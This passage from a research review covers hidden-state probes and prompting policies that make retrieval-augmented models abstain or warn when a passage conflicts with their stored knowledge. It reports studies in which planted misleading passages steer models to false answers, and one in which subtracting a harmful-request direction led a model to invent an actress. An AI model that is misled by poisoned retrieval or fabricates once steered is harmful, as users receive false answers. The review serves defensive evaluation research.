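No published study appears to have tested a system in which a conflict probe on a single hidden state triggers a warning or an abstention, though a few have tested similar systems.

*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* uses a conflict probe to help the model follow the passage, rather than to trigger abstention or a warning. The system keeps the retrieved statements most similar to the question and puts markers around those that the probe classifies as conflicting. Further training increases the model's attention to the marked text.

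More accurate probes led to higher scores. On FaithEval, Llama-3.1-8B had an F1 score of 61.7 without a probe and 60.3 with one that guessed at random. The score rose to 65.7 with a probe that was 56.4% accurate and to 74.4 with one that was 86.7% accurate. This is good evidence that a conflict signal can improve a working system's score. But the gain of 12.7 points overstates the benefit, because the version without a probe did worse than the ordinary model reading the whole passage, which scored 66.9. Answers also score higher when they agree with the passage, and FaithEval's passages are often deliberately false. In those cases, a higher score means that the system gave the user the false answer more often.

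*Trust or Abstain?* (2026) is closer to the system described above. It uses internal representations to choose among four actions: trust the model's memory, trust the passage, trust both, or abstain. The experimenters had four models answer questions from five conflict datasets with and without the passage, and recorded which answers were correct. This gave about 69,000 question-and-passage pairs per model. The labels therefore show which source is right, which a plain conflict probe can't learn from its own labels. The method also needs several reasoning traces for each question, so it takes much more computation than reading one hidden state.

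Setiawan's August 2026 experiment tests abstention under misleading passages without using hidden states. Phi-4-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B answered questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts. Each prompt contained five passages. In the misleading condition, one supported a swapped answer and the other four contained no answer. For example, a passage about who sang "I'm Gonna Run Away from You" named Anne Archer instead of Tami Lynn. Setiawan counted any answer to a misleading prompt as a failure, even a correct one.

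When all five passages lacked the answer, models told to abstain if necessary answered at most 1% of the time. One misleading passage raised this to 41.6%, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted name. The table compares this instruction with four other policies, averaged over models and datasets. The last column covers only questions the model answered correctly from good passages under the plain instruction, so the row for that instruction has a zero.

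| Policy | Answered with a misleading passage (%) | Answered with good passages (%) | Wrongly abstained with good passages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of abstention | 58.2 | 91.7 | 0.2 |
| Abstain if information is missing | 41.6 | 79.3 | 0.0 |
| Reason first about whether to abstain | 37.8 | 78.5 | 5.3 |
| Abstain if the closed-book answer differs | 13.3 | 33.4 | 49.8 |
| Abstain if a passage contradicts the closed-book answer | 14.0 | 54.7 | 31.0 |

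The first three policies test whether a model detects a misleading passage, which need not contradict the model's stored knowledge. The last two check directly for context-memory conflict. In the fourth, the model answers again without passages, and the system abstains if this closed-book answer differs from the first answer and the model's stated confidence in the closed-book answer is at least 50 out of 100. In the fifth, a separate language-inference model checks whether any passage contradicts the closed-book answer.

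The fourth policy prevented about two-thirds of the misled answers that remained under the plain instruction, but it also discarded half of the correct answers from good passages. Much of this loss probably occurred because good passages often contradicted wrong stored answers, since the models' closed-book accuracy was only 12% on the questions with a misleading version. Some of it comes from wording, because two versions of the same answer count as a conflict unless their words overlap almost completely. A perfect conflict probe would avoid the wording problem but would still flag good passages that contradict wrong stored answers. If one question in 20 came with a misleading passage, switching from the plain instruction to the fourth policy would prevent about 14 misled answers per 1,000 questions and withhold about 436 answers based on good passages.

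These checks can also miss wrong answers. If the model has stored the same wrong answer that the passage supports, there is no conflict to detect. In many other cases, the model had no stored answer to compare with the passage. Without passages, Phi declined to answer 95% of the HotpotQA questions, so the conflict checks had almost no effect for that model.

A simpler trigger would be the model's own uncertainty, but it seems to work badly when a passage conflicts with what the model knows. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2025) tested three models on questions from the same two datasets. They sampled 15 answers to each question without a passage, with a correct passage and with a misleading one. They then selected clear context-memory conflicts, which were questions that a model mostly got right by itself and mostly got wrong after reading the misleading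 passage. On these questions, the measured uncertainty stayed low or fell further, but it would need to rise to be a useful trigger.

Their measure has a weakness. For the K highest logits a₁ to a_K, the uncertainty is

K / Σ(aₖ + 1)

Adding the same amount to every logit lowers this number without changing the model's probabilities. A passage could therefore reduce the measured uncertainty without making the model more confident in the usual sense. But Abbas and colleagues also found output probabilities nearly useless for identifying an answer's source while the passages were in the prompt, so the practical conclusion is probably right.

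Zhou and colleagues also trained probes to predict whether an answer was correct. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the best probe for each model had an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.82, compared with 0.77 to 0.81 for the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. The probes' advantage was larger on TruthfulQA. But they ran these tests without passages in the prompt, so the scores don't show whether a probe would catch confident errors caused by misleading passages.

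### Tests on unanswerable questions and logic problems

Researchers have tested hidden-state triggers more thoroughly on tasks where no passage contradicts the model's stored knowledge. These experiments test whether a signal that performs well in a probing experiment also improves decisions about when to answer.

The best result comes from *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which used questions with no known answer or with missing information. Nguyen and colleagues start from a logit margin, which is the highest score of any token that could begin an answer minus the highest score of any token that could begin a phrase such as "I don't know". On average, the margin favored answering for 27% of unanswerable questions. The margin is a sum of contributions from all the attention heads and MLP blocks, so they looked for the few components that matter most to it,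 typically about 5% of them. They then trained a small network on those components' separate contributions.

Across ten models and three datasets, using the network to decide whether to answer gave the correct decision 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points more often than using the sign of the margin. The rate of needless abstention fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. The same type of network trained on randomly chosen components averaged only about 69%, no better than the margin, which suggests that the improvement did not come from moving the threshold alone. The advantage carried over to two new datasets, averaging 6.9 points and appearing in all 24 combinations of model and dataset.

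These results show that an internal signal can be a good trigger for abstention when abstaining is the right response, as it is for an unanswerable question. Labels that mark a conflict between a passage and the model's stored knowledge wouldn't indicate whether the model should abstain.

Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (*Knowing When Not to Answer*, 2026) reported a less encouraging result in October with a system much like the one described above. A logistic regression probe uses the hidden state at the last prompt token to estimate whether the question is unanswerable. If the calibrated probability exceeds 0.5, the software replaces the answer with a fixed statement of abstention. They trained each probe on some datasets and tested it on another. The table gives the share of 2,368 questions on which each model answered correctly or rightly abstained.

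| Model | Ordinary answers | Hidden-state gate | One-line instruction to abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37.8% | 58.9% | 63.6% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 37.8% | 52.5% | 61.1% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 42.7% | 60.9% | 66.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 31.5% | 51.5% | 58.2% |

The gate did much better than doing nothing, but adding one sentence to the prompt worked better in every model. Kamiński and colleagues attribute this to the gate's threshold. In Qwen and Granite, the gate fired on 94% to 99% of the mathematics questions and on none of the questions from SQuAD 2.0, which come with a passage that may lack the answer. Within each dataset, the probe usually ranked questions better than chance. A probe can therefore have a good AUROC on new datasets and still be useless at a fixed threshold.

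How well the probes transferred depended on why the questions were unanswerable. The AUROC was 0.77 to 0.97 between two sets of mathematics problems with missing information, and 0.77 to 0.90 between two sets of passages without the answer. Probes trained on questions that nobody can answer scored 0.46 to 0.57 on one of the mathematics sets, which is close to guessing. A probe for missing information may therefore detect contradictions poorly, since contradiction is a different problem.

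Kamiński and colleagues also tried the gate in conversations where the user reveals a task bit by bit. When the gate fired, the model asked a clarifying question instead of answering. Between 74% and 88% of these questions came when information was missing, compared with 54% to 58% of questions asked at random times. But the gate significantly improved the final result in only two of four models and made it worse in one. A gate with perfect information about when to ask was at most 8 percentage points better than the probe, so most of the difficulty lay in what happened after the gate fired. They don't recommend deploying their gates as a safeguard.

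A probe may also add little to surface features such as length and token probability. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, tested this on logic problems with a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its layers four times for every token. The system keeps only the answers it scores highest and abstains on the rest. When it kept 70% of the answers, 92.6% of those were correct if the scoring used both hidden states and surface features, compared with 88.4% if it used surface features alone.

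This gain depends on reading the reasoning up to the final-answer line, and the reasoning has often stated the conclusion by then. Kirin also built a probe that reads only the first 48 tokens, before the model has stated any answer. This probe added nothing measurable once the system could compare four finished answers to the same question and use their length and probability, along with simple features of the question.

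That comparison might turn out differently for context-memory conflicts, though nobody seems to have tried it. Agreement among samples works as a check only if errors differ from one sample to the next. Zhou and colleagues found that a misleading passage tends to make nearly all of a model's sampled answers wrong, and Setiawan found that most such answers repeat the planted name. Several samples could then agree on the same false answer, and a conflict probe would add more.

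Once an internal signal has flagged a conflict, another way to make the model abstain is to add an abstention direction to its hidden states. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, used pairs of questions that differ in one phrase, such as "Who wrote the novel Pride and Prejudice?" and the same question about an invented novel. They averaged the difference in hidden states over 64 such pairs, and did the same for ambiguous questions and harmful requests. Adding these directions in the middle layers of Qwen3-4B made it abstain more on ambiguous questions and invented subjects, and subtracting them made it abstain less.

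Steering has side effects that make it unattractive as a response to a conflict. At some layers, adding a direction also made the model abstain more on questions it should answer. Steering along one of the three directions also affected the behavior associated with the others. In one example, the model first answered that it didn't recognise a character, but invented an actress for the role after the direction for harmful requests was subtracted. Itai and colleagues studied two small models and didn't test any rule for deciding when to steer. When a probe flags a conflict, displaying a fixed message is simpler and safer than steering.

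### Access, retraining and long answers

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can copy its hidden states. Customers of a closed model generally can't, so its provider would have to build the abstention or warning system. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) points out that even comparing the model's exact output probabilities with and without the passage requires access to the logits. The paper instead has the model state its own answer before weighing the evidence. The passage is already in the prompt, so this answer may differ from the one the model would have given without it. Where a provider exposes output scores, the logit margin on a direct question about the conflict is a signal that takes less compute.

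Each model needs its own probe, because hidden states have different dimensions and meanings in different models, and the labels for a conflict probe depend on what that model has stored. After an update, the operator would have to ask all the closed-book questions again, since a passage that contradicted the old model may agree with the new one. Kirin found that probes for ranking candidate answers worked without retraining on closely related versions of a model, but in a small test they scored at or below chance when used to predict whether the model's own answers were correct. The threshold also needs checking, and the results of Kamiński and colleagues suggest doing this separately for each kind of question.

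A single score at the end of the prompt may be enough for a one-word answer. A report on a company might draw on many facts from several documents, and if only one contradicts the model's memory, a single score can't show which. A probe that scores every token, like that of Tang and colleagues, could help locate it. But they gave conflict tokens extra weight in training, which inflates the conflict scores, so an operator would have to correct the scores before treating them as probabilities.

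Checking many claims also multiplies the false alarms. If an answer contains n claims without a conflict and the probe raises a false alarm on each with probability f, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

assuming the errors are independent. For 20 claims, a 10% false-alarm rate puts at least one false warning on 88% of answers, and even a 1% rate puts one on 18%. Attaching each warning to a particular sentence would make it easier to check, but the number of false warnings would stay the same.
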